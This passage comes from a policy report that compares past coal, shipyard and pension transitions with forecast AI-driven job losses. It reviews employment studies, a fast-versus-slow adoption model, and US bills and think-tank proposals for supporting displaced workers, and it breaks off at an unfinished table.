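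The distribution of costs fits this account. Consumers paid more than producers in almost every country, and the gap was larger where federations had a regular role. But the evidence is weaker than the contrast between countries suggests, because only nine of the 18 changed how closely they involved the federations during the period. When they did, policy shifted by about a third as much as the differences between countries would imply, so much of the contrast may come from other lasting national differences.

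Finnegan's theory fits the coal cases well, since the Netherlands and Germany combine proportional voting with organised bargaining and Britain does not. It fits the other cases badly. Sweden also combines the two but still spent heavily on its shipyards, while Canada and Britain passed long-range pension reforms under winner-takes-all elections. One reason pensions might differ, according to Finnegan, is that organised groups can fight over who gets a future pension but cannot keep the benefits of a stable climate for themselves.

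Research on the 1973 oil crisis resolves part of the conflict. *The Institutional Sources of Economic Transformation* concludes that proportional voting and strong welfare states help governments impose costs on consumers, while an autonomous civil service and organised bargaining help them impose costs on producers. Mine closures impose costs on producers, so this could explain why union participation helped in Limburg and the Ruhr, and why Sweden could change its pensions without it. It does not explain what happened with the Swedish shipyards.

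Bargaining can also protect the industry that needs to shrink. Campos and colleagues attribute the high cost and late end date of Germany's coal-power phase-out to union bargaining. Britain gave up coal power quickly after 2015, partly because the coal industry had no established way to block the change, though few British miners were left to displace by then. Veto powers can likewise stop a reform from passing or protect it afterwards. In 2012, for example, Germany's upper house blocked cuts to renewable energy subsidies. Campos and colleagues conclude that no institutional arrangement works everywhere.

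Atteridge and Strambo put more weight on local institutions, which are not among the six features. In Newcastle, the state government's first efforts reportedly made matters worse, and its support became useful only once it backed a plan that local people had drawn up. An earlier review by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), which also published the four case studies, identified strong local leadership as a common factor in smoother closures. These findings need not conflict with the table, since local leaders can improve what happens to a town after a closure even if only a national government can set the date. But local organisations in Newcastle and South Africa struggled to keep going once the crisis had passed, which is an argument for giving them secure funding at the start.

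### How much eleven cases can show

With so few cases, a feature can match the outcome by luck. Two of the six industrial cases had long notice. If a feature appeared in two of the six at random, it would pick out exactly those two once in 15 times. With six independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (14/15)⁶ ≈ 34 per cent.

Arranging work or income first matches timely preparation perfectly, but that result needs support from other evidence. The eleven cases are not independent, since three are British, two Swedish and two American. Anyone scoring them also knows how they ended, which makes it easy to judge a timetable as proper or vague according to the outcome.

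The cases are also unusual. Researchers study Limburg because its closure was orderly and the British coalfields because theirs was not, which exaggerates the contrast. SEI cites an analysis of more than 1,000 mine closures between 1981 and 2009, about three-quarters of which were unplanned or premature. All eleven cases come from rich countries with welfare systems. The collapse did more harm in the Free State goldfields, where the safety net was weak, so a feature that helped in Germany might achieve little there.

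Whether a case counts as a success also depends on what is measured. The favourable Dutch record covers only miners. IISG's *A Just Energy Transition?* (2025), a project description from a social history institute in Amsterdam, covers the whole supply chain, including transport and processing, and describes many workers left unemployed. In Rochester, the number and variety of firms grew after Kodak's decline, while wages fell and inequality rose. At least a third of the 154 publications that SEI reviewed did not report what the policy measures achieved. Comparing cases by length of notice avoids some of this difficulty, but the notice periods do not all end at the same kind of event.

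### Ranking the features

Ranked by the strength of the evidence that they contribute to timely preparation, the features come in this order:

1. A body with the power to decide seems necessary. Every government that gave long notice had one, but so did several that gave almost none.
2. A dated timetable also seems necessary, because workers cannot plan without a date. Whether adding a default provision leads to earlier action is unproven.
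3. Work or income arranged in advance is helpful. The Dutch and German closures and the Spanish votes all suggest that it makes a closure easier to accept, although long notice also gives a government more time to arrange it.
4. A seat for the losers is helpful in closures when they bargain over the terms. It can cause delay when they can bargain over whether to close at all, and pension reforms have succeeded without it.
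5. A forecast that someone must answer is promising but unproven. The case for it rests mainly on Canada and the United States, which differed in other ways.
6. Money set aside in advance is unproven as a cause of early decisions, and a large reserve may even delay them. It is still worth having, because it makes a promise to workers less dependent on a failing company or a later budget.

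## How the forecast AI shock differs from the earlier ones

British planners in 1967 forecast how many miners the country would employ in 1975. The best-known AI forecasts of late 2026 instead predict when machines will be able to do certain work, and do not estimate how many people will lose their jobs.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027. His *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) argues that AI will soon match the best AI researchers, and that automated research will then produce many years of progress in one. Part of the evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, which concluded that Anthropic, a leading developer, was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because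 it used AI in its research. Some of the other evidence comes from the AI companies themselves, which have a stake in the answer, as the Coal Board did.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. He doubts that better software can keep speeding up AI research while the supply of chips and data stays roughly fixed. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that such a speed-up would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50 per cent.

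The dates 2030 and 2040 partly refer to different events, because an AI system could match the best accountants years before most firms handed their accounts over to it. Patel does not think today's models could take over all office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that they still lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity.

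Official assessments are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it is plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) calls the net effect on jobs uncertain but says some workers are at risk.

### What has happened to jobs so far

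*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the paper found no sign of widespread job losses.

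Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. If it had grown equally fast in both, the exposed occupations would now employ more young people, and the shortfall is

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 per cent.

The same measure was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly reduced hiring of young people rather than dismissing them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

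Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which makes expensive credit a less likely explanation. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You’re (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in official records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in ten quarters, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

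Working from home is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be those that moved out of the office after the pandemic, and they consider it premature to blame AI for the fall. An employer might well take on fewer beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after adjusting for remote work.

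French data show a similar fall in hiring. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (October 2026), found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, while firms that used AI intensively did not differ clearly from others in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29:

| Change from November 2022 to March 2026 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
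|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The difference in hiring shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Part of the French decline may reflect fewer people leaving their jobs (second row of the table). If 20 of a firm's 100 employees leave each year, it has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If only 15 leave, it has to hire only 15, a quarter fewer.

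Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Together, the studies make it fairly certain that the job market for beginners has weakened in American and French occupations exposed to AI, but it is uncertain how much AI contributed.

If AI is the cause, most of the first people it has hurt are not displaced workers, because they were never dismissed from a job. Wage insurance can't help a graduate whom no firm hires, because the graduate has no previous wage to insure, and is also forty years too young for an early-retirement bridge. Young people in Limburg and Malmö were in a similar position after the mines and the shipyard closed, and the support for displaced workers largely didn't reach them.

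### AI compared with coal, ships and pensions

| | Coal | Ships | Pensions | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Fewer miners | Fewer shipyard workers | Higher cost | Disputed for total jobs |
| Size | A known workforce, such as 45,000 in the Netherlands | Output down to about a third of its peak | Pensioner numbers known, cost less so | No agreed estimate |
| Date | Known to within several years | About three years ahead | Decades ahead | 2030, 2040 or later |
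| Place | Particular pits and towns | A few ports | The whole country | Occupations found in most regions |
| What sets the pace | Fuel prices and subsidies | World orders and rival yards | Births, deaths and pension law | Private firms in several countries |

It is harder to predict whether AI will raise or lower employment in an industry, because AI need not reduce demand for what the industry sells. Customers stopped wanting Dutch coal, so no improvement in mining could have saved the pits. If AI makes software or legal advice cheaper, people may want more of it, and employment will then depend on how many workers it takes to supply it.

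The disagreement over dates greatly affects planning. From November 2026, Patel's date leaves a lead time of three to four years, about what shipbuilding countries had in 1976, while Erdil's leaves about 14 years, within the range for Dutch coal. The forecasts also change quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other people who revised their dates after METR's report, as well as many sceptics.

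A government cannot draw up a list of closures for AI the way the Dutch did for their mines, because the most exposed workers are spread across thousands of employers. In the French study, they include translators, journalists, word-processing operators and economic analysts. This spread can help people find new work, since a translator in Paris who loses her job has many more employers nearby than a miner in South Wales had. The advantage shrinks if those employers are all cutting the same kinds of job. Research on which places are most exposed, and which could adapt, is at an early stage, as the title of Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* suggests.

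Ministers could slow a mine's decline by subsidising it, but no single government controls how fast AI improves. The leading developers are private companies, mostly American, with strong competitors in China. A country that restrained only its own developers would lose ground to its rivals. Slowing progress everywhere would probably take an international agreement, and Patel argues that antagonising China makes such an agreement harder to reach. Governments have more influence over how fast domestic firms adopt AI, for instance through employment law and their own purchasing.

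### A model of fast and slow adoption

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, asks what happens if the same amount of automation arrives at different speeds. The model assumes that AI will eventually automate 35 per cent of the work people do, and that firms have already carried out a tenth of this. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest halfway through and slow again at the end. If *a* is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened and *k* is the speed of adoption, the share of the workforce displaced each year is

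0.35 × *k* × *a* × (1 − *a*).

Speed affects when people lose their jobs, but not how many lose them. AI eventually displaces another 31.5 per cent of the workforce, which is nine-tenths of 35 per cent.

Displaced workers then have to retrain or find another way into new work, and the system can handle only a limited number each year. Levy Yeyati sets the limit at 2.6 per cent of the workforce, equal to the share displaced in the worst year of the slow transition. Without a queue, the move into new work would take about nine and a half months on average, based on American training records. By the model's formula, the average rises to about a year when 1 per cent of the workforce is waiting, about two years at 5 per cent and nearly four at 10 per cent.

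People in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring. They take it if leaving is worth more to them than continuing to wait. A longer queue makes waiting less attractive. So does the prospect of lower pay at the end of it, because retrained workers who arrive at the same time push down wages in the industries that hire them.

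| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time for adoption to go from 10 to 90 per cent | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Displaced in the peak year, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Time until the peak | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8% | 26% |
| The same people as a share of the workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |

Firms have little reason to take the queue of displaced workers into account. At the peak of the slow transition, each extra displaced worker costs the others in the queue a total of 1.29 years' average earnings, because they wait longer or give up. If the same worker lost the job five years later, that cost would be 0.46 years' earnings. An employer that automates at the peak does not pay the difference, so it may go ahead even when waiting would be better for society.

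### Which assumptions drive the result

The 8 per cent is an input that Levy Yeyati took from a 2024 survey of displaced American workers, adjusting the model until the slow transition reproduced it. The model predicts that the share would more than triple on the fast path, but this result depends heavily on how many people the system can handle. With half the capacity, 24 per cent leave on the slow path and 45 per cent on the fast one. Nobody has measured the real capacity, and Levy Yeyati treats it as a scenario.

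The assumed limit of 2.6 per cent would be about 4.5 million people a year in the United States. The main federal scheme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, less than 1 per cent of that number, so the government directly controls little of the capacity. This doesn't mean the limit is too high, because most people find new work without a government course.

The amount of automation is also an assumption, and it strongly affects whether a fast transition leaves society better off. In the main scenario, the fast transition does so only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 per cent from its starting level. That threshold falls to 3.8 per cent if AI automates 25 per cent of work and rises to 9.9 per cent if it automates 45 per cent. The threshold also depends on how much people value their time outside work. Changing the shape of the queue formula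 hardly affects it, and letting capacity grow by 5 per cent a year lowers it only to 6.5 per cent.

Many British miners moved onto sickness benefits or retired early, which supports the idea that displaced workers leave the labour force when the alternative is a long wait. But the miners' main obstacle was a shortage of jobs. In the model, the bottleneck is retraining, and the industries that hire retrained workers can always absorb more of them at a lower wage. If AI also reduced demand for labour in those industries, more training places would help less than the model implies.

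### The case that AI will create work or pay for the losses

Whether a firm that uses AI needs fewer people depends on how much more it sells:

workers needed = output ÷ output per worker.

If AI raises a firm's output per worker by 25 per cent and lower prices raise its sales by 40 per cent, the firm needs 12 per cent more workers. If sales rise by only 10 per cent, it needs 12 per cent fewer.

*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew even in occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable. The effect depended on how firms used AI. Employment rose when they used it for computer security, for example, and fell when they used it for administration. This is evidence against assuming that exposure to AI means job losses. However, the firms that adopted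 AI may have been about to grow anyway, and they may have taken customers from competitors that then cut jobs.

Earlier technologies also destroyed particular jobs, but overall employment continued and real wages rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to the generality of human abilities, which let people move to work that machines could not do. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment from today's AI. It would be a much weaker reason if AI came to match the best experts in every field, as Patel forecasts, because such AI could also do much of the new work.

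Even if many people lose their jobs, AI could create enough income to compensate them. If the state paid half the average wage to everyone who left the labour force on Levy Yeyati's fast path, it would cost about 2.5 per cent of national income, assuming, as the model does, that wages make up 60 per cent of that income. In two OECD scenarios used in the paper, AI raises productivity by about 4 and 9 per cent, so a country could probably afford the payments.

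Even if the winners from AI can afford to compensate the losers, they may not do so, which is the problem the workers in Fernandez and Rodrik's model faced. Much of the profit from AI may also go to companies in other countries, where displaced workers' own governments cannot easily tax it.

### Signs that would separate the two views early

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The table may help identify what evidence to look for.

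| Sign | If AI mainly replaces workers | If AI raises demand for them | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs | Starts to fall too | Keeps growing | No gap like the one for young workers in the US |
| Permanent contracts ending in exposed jobs | More, through dismissals | No rise in dismissals | Fewer among young people in France |
| Young people's jobs in other occupations | Too few to make up the loss | Enough to make up the loss | Up 10% in the US sample, but total youth employment down 2% |
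| Employment at firms that use AI | Falls behind other firms | Grows faster | Faster growth in one French study, no clear difference in another |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Falls | Rises | Little sign of adjustment in US base pay |

Most of these readings still fit either view. The first sign would probably be the most informative. Experienced workers have kept their jobs so far, and neither remote work nor a shortage of training for beginners would easily explain a sudden fall in their employment. It would also help to look separately at jobs that are exposed to AI but rarely done from home. If junior hiring fell there too, Lambert and Schindler's explanation would be much weaker.

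Job figures may arrive too late to help much if adoption is fast. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, displacement peaks after 2.2 years, so a government that reviewed the evidence once a year would get two reviews before the peak. Adoption gives an earlier warning. It rises from 10 per cent to 13 per cent after one year on the slow path and to 23 per cent on the fast one, when most of the displacement is still to come. To see the difference, statistical offices would have to ask firms how much work they had handed over to AI, since a firm that uses it to draft emails and one that has automated its whole accounts department would both answer yes if asked only whether they use it.

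## What governments have prepared for AI job losses, and what is proposed

By early December 2026 members of the US Congress had written many bills on AI and jobs, but none appears to have become law. People who lose work to AI therefore depend on programmes that governments designed for factory closures and recessions.

### What is already law

Most existing protection starts when an employer dismisses people. American firms with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A British employer planning 100 or more redundancies at one site must start consulting staff at least 45 days before the first dismissal. The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps pay for retraining and job search. Since 2021 its rules have covered job losses caused by automation, but a country normally needs at least 200 displaced workers to apply. In April 2025 Singapore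 began paying up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose their jobs involuntarily and had earned no more than S$5,000 a month.

An employer that simply stops hiring beginners, as many seem to have done in occupations exposed to AI, sets off none of these measures.

American unemployment insurance usually lasts up to 26 weeks, and the states set much of the detail. The trade programme that offered retraining and wage insurance ended in 2022. The most recent federal step, proposed in November 2026, is the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026). It would make benefits harder to claim by requiring claimants to complete at least five job-search activities a week or meet an equivalent standard. The department wants more consistent rules across states, and some activities other than contacting employers would count. But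 a translator whose whole occupation is shrinking might run out of suitable vacancies long before completing 130 activities, the total for 26 weeks at five a week.

### Bills to measure the problem

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief by Mittal and Manning, reviews six bills that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. They mostly aim to collect better data or support training. Three of them show how the data would reach the government:

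- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).
- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would have federal agencies forecast how AI will change the workforce. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed it, as Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reported.
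- The Economy of the Future Commission Act, also bipartisan, would set up a commission to report on AI's likely effects within seven months and recommend legislation within 13, according to MeriTalk.

Mittal and Manning doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Suppose a company loses a big client, buys AI software and dismisses 100 people in the same quarter. It could honestly report 100 AI-related layoffs or none. It might also prefer one answer, since investors may like to hear about automation while customers may not. Layoff reports would also leave out the graduates the company never hired.

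The PREPARE Act would avoid part of this problem by adding questions about work instead of motives to federal surveys, covering how people use AI and which occupations it affects most. Its sponsors promoted the bill at a Senate hearing in July 2026, where experts said AI's biggest effect might be to change people's tasks rather than cause mass unemployment, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The surveys could reveal AI adoption before layoffs begin. But the bill would not require anyone to act on the forecasts, and the commission's advice would not bind Congress.

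In its brief, GovAI also asks whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI displaced people quickly. The commission alone would take 13 months to recommend legislation, about half the time job losses take to peak on the fast path in Levy Yeyati's model. But GovAI also sees a real risk of wasting money on a large programme for losses that never come.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

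### Senator Wyden's bill

In October 2026, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a much larger change, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. It would raise ordinary unemployment benefits, extend them when unemployment is high and add support for retraining. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the act as preparation for AI job losses.

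Under the draft text, Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly payment would be

weekly benefit = the lower of 75 per cent of weekly earnings in the best recent quarter, or the state's maximum.

A state could not set its maximum weekly benefit below two-thirds of its average weekly wage, or $800 if that average is $1,200. With an $800 maximum, someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get $750, but a programmer who had earned $2,000 would get $800, 40 per cent of her old pay. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI pay well, so the cap would limit their workers' benefits more than it would have limited those of most shipyard workers.

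A new "jobseeker's allowance" would cover people outside ordinary unemployment insurance. In the 2025 bill that Wyden built on, the allowance was $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total, and people entering the labour force for the first time could claim it, according to the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). It is one of the few proposals that would help graduates who cannot find a first job.

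People displaced by AI could also claim Transition Wages while they retrain. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes up to 26 extra weeks of support, but also cites a report of income support lasting up to two years. The length matters because a displaced worker with a mortgage is unlikely to start a two-year course with only six months of income.

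The new minimum standards would take effect by January 2028. Democrats were in the minority in the Senate when Wyden published the draft, and Blake thought it was unlikely to pass without Republican support. In an October poll that Blake cites, nearly 80 per cent of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI very or extremely important, but that doesn't show which bill they would pay for.

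### When the benefit trigger would fire

Under the 2025 bill, claimants would get 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits if the three-month average unemployment rate, in their state or nationally, reached 5.5 per cent, or if the national average rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. The extra weeks would increase to 26 at 6.5 per cent, 39 at 7.5 per cent and 52 at 8.5 per cent.

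Press reports of Wyden's bill describe the last step as doubling benefits from 26 weeks to 52. In the 2025 bill, the 52 weeks were added to the ordinary 26, for a total of 78.

Whether losses in a few occupations would set off the trigger depends on how many people are out of work at the same time. If layoffs continue for at least as long as each person is unemployed, then roughly

rise in unemployment rate = occupations' share of the workforce × share of them laid off per year × years out of work.

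Suppose unemployment starts at 4.5 per cent and the affected occupations employ 6 per cent of the workforce. If a fifth of those workers lose their jobs in a year and each takes six months to find another job, the unemployment rate rises by 0.6 percentage points (6 × 0.2 × 0.5). The table applies the thresholds of the 2025 bill to this case and three others.

| Losses in the affected occupations | Time out of work | Unemployment at its peak | Extra weeks of benefits |
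|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of jobs, over two years | 6 months | 4.8% | None |
| A fifth of jobs, in one year | 6 months | 5.1% | 13 |
| All jobs, in one year | 6 months | 7.5% | 39 |
| Three-quarters of jobs, in one year | 12 months | 9% | 52 |

Even if every job in these occupations were lost, unemployment would not reach the 8.5 per cent step as long as people found new work within six months. The 52-week extension is a measure for a deep recession. It would help with AI job losses only if they were very widespread or displaced workers stayed unemployed for a long time.

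The half-point rule is more sensitive, but it can switch off too early. If layoffs continued at the same pace for several years, unemployment would settle at 5.1 per cent. The lowest rate of the previous 12 months would then also rise towards 5.1, and the extra weeks would stop even though people were still losing their jobs just as fast. The rule could also fail to switch on. If a quarter of the displaced workers in the second case immediately stopped looking for work, they would no longer count as unemployed, so the rate would rise by only 0.45 points and nobody would get extra weeks.

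Results would differ between states. In a state where the same occupations made up 15 per cent of the workforce, unemployment would rise by 1.5 points to 6 per cent, enough to trigger 13 extra weeks of benefits under the state rule. Every eligible claimant in the state would get them, including a bricklayer whose work AI had not affected.

The trigger may work better if employers automate mainly during slumps. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of automation-related job losses come in the first year of a recession. In that case, other job losses would also raise unemployment, so the extra weeks would reach most displaced workers before their ordinary benefits ran out.

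Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a trigger that would fire less often. According to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*, it would start an automatic response across the federal government if national unemployment exceeded 5.5 per cent for two quarters in a row. The loss of a fifth of the jobs in the example would not set it off.

### Who would pay

Several proposals would make the AI industry pay for the support. Wyden wants an excise tax on data-centre operators and an end to several of their tax breaks. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) would also raise money from AI infrastructure, but expressly avoids taxing the use of AI. According to PolicyRisk's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, the bill has a five-year funding plan and would create a transition board. The money would pay for training accounts and for helping employers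 keep or redeploy staff. Displaced workers, recent graduates and people whose wages had fallen would get priority.

Data centres are easy to find and measure, which makes the tax hard to evade. But their location is a poor guide to where AI displaces workers. A data centre in Virginia may serve customers in Germany, while an American insurer can automate its claims department using computers abroad. If the tax is high enough, developers may also build them elsewhere.

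Schatz would tax AI companies' revenue instead, and use the money for retraining, income support and health cover. The draft would also help state and local governments hire people whose jobs had disappeared, much as the Dutch moved government offices to Limburg. Another bill, which Fortune (2026) describes, would raise more money when more people need help. Its two tax rates would start at 2 and 3 per cent when unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and rise with unemployment. But most of the revenue would arrive after the job losses, so the government would have to borrow at first or save some of the earlier receipts. The rates would also rise when AI had not caused the unemployment, for example if an oil shock put builders out of work.

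Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would create an "AI Horizon Fund" financed by industry. Supporters quoted by Kelly's office include the Teamsters and teachers' unions, which praise the bill for giving workers a say (Office of Senator Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

An alternative is to charge employers for layoffs. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that employers' contributions to some insurance programmes rise when they lay people off, but often only up to a cap, so a firm already at the cap pays nothing more for further layoffs. Removing the cap would make firms bear more of the cost their layoffs impose on others, but it could also make them more reluctant to hire beginners.

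### Plans from task forces and think tanks

The most detailed recent plan comes from a bipartisan task force set up by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy organisation, and the chipmaker Nvidia. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, published in December 2026, makes 19 recommendations for governments and others to design or carry out, ideally within 12 to 24 months.

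The task force found no mass unemployment from AI and considered the causes of weak entry-level hiring unclear, but it thought it prudent to prepare for difficult scenarios. It recommends a data partnership, led by the Labor Department, to combine information from companies, states and colleges. It also wants governments to set measurable labour-market thresholds in advance that would trigger more support for workers. Governments could then prepare without first settling whether Patel or Erdil is right about the pace of AI.

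For workers, the plan includes paid entry-level placements, help with relocation, portable learning accounts and AI-specific adjustment assistance, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). An "AI Prosperity Fund" would support the transition, but the plan does not specify its size or whether the money would come from the AI industry, existing training budgets or other revenue. Nvidia has an interest in that choice because a tax on data centres would fall on its customers.

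Getting better data is also complicated. EconoTimes reports two estimates of the share of American workers who use generative AI, 45 per cent in a paper from May 2026 and 40.5 per cent in an update from August. The corresponding shares of working hours were 6.3 and 5.3 per cent. If a threshold for help depended on such a measure, a one-percentage-point revision could decide whether thousands of people received it.

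The Washington think tank Equitable Growth argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that governments should help workers now, even though the pace and scale of job losses are uncertain. This argument is most convincing for measures that would be useful in any case, such as better advisers. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, also written for Equitable Growth, argues that very large job losses would need other responses too.

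*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes a separate form of protection and estimates its cost. Whether any such insurance is affordable depends mainly on how many people claim it. The old American wage insurance paid its average recipient about $5,600. If 1 million people a year received that much, the payments would total $5.6 billion. In the peak year of Levy Yeyati's slow transition, roughly 4.5 million people would be displaced, and paying all of them the same amount would cost about $25 billion. In the peak year of the fast transition, it would cost about $85 billion.

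Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups policies into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts" and argues for combining them. Most of the money in the bills before Congress would go to buffers, such as longer-lasting benefits, and to training. Third Way, a centrist think tank, puts training first in its "AI Disruption Plan".

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) would give unions the largest role, by having them run unemployment benefits and retraining. Workers would deal with an organisation that could also bargain with employers over how they use AI. Union-linked funds already pay unemployment benefits in Sweden. But union membership in the United States is at a historic low, so unions would have to build offices and expertise in many occupations where they have few members. Republicans would also have little reason to vote for a scheme designed to strengthen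 unions.

A commission led by Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House, plans to publish policy "playbooks" over about a year, according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*. The commission hopes to influence presidential candidates' platforms, which suggests it expects some of the main decisions to come after the 2028 election.

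### Slowing the arrival of stronger AI

Governments could also try to gain time by slowing the technology. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same month, the administration used export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The American government can therefore act quickly to delay a particular product, although it did not do so to protect jobs.

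Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If three such models separated today's AI from one that could replace most office workers, waits of 90 days would give governments about nine more months to prepare, which is long enough to set up a benefit scheme but not to train a nurse.

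The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, job losses would peak about eight months after that.

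David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The term describes rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Large developers can more easily pay for compliance staff and withstand long waits than new competitors can, so even people who accept the case for safety should answer the objection. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the few most powerful models, because small companies do not train those. For workers, the plan's main limitation is that delaying new models does not slow firms' adoption of existing ones.

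### How the proposals score on the six features

The table scores each proposal as if Congress or the government had adopted it. "Power to decide" means someone could start or expand support without a new law.

| Proposal | Forecast someone must answer | Power to decide | Seat for losers | Timetable with default | Money in advance | Work or income first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job Impacts Clarity Act | No | No | No | No | No | No |
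| PREPARE Act | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Economy of the Future Commission | Partly | No | Unclear | Dates for reports only | No | No |
| Wyden's bill and tax package | No | Yes | No | Trigger | Partly | Yes |
| Warner's transition fund | No | Partly | Unclear | Five-year plan | Yes | Partly |
| Kelly's bill | No | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| Schatz's drafts | No | Yes | Unclear | Trigger | Partly | Yes |
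| December task force plan | Partly | Partly | No | Trigger without figures | No | Partly |

The bipartisan bills would mostly improve forecasts, while the bills that would pay for support come mainly from Democrats. No proposal in the table includes both a forecast that ministers must respond to and a funded programme that starts automatically. The SAFE AI Act would score on the criterion of power to decide, but it would not prepare workers.

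### A worked preparation plan

The following plan is for an imaginary country with 10 million workers, an average wage of $50,000 and company profits of $100 billion a year. It combines features from the historical cases with parts of the current proposals.

| Part | Rule | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
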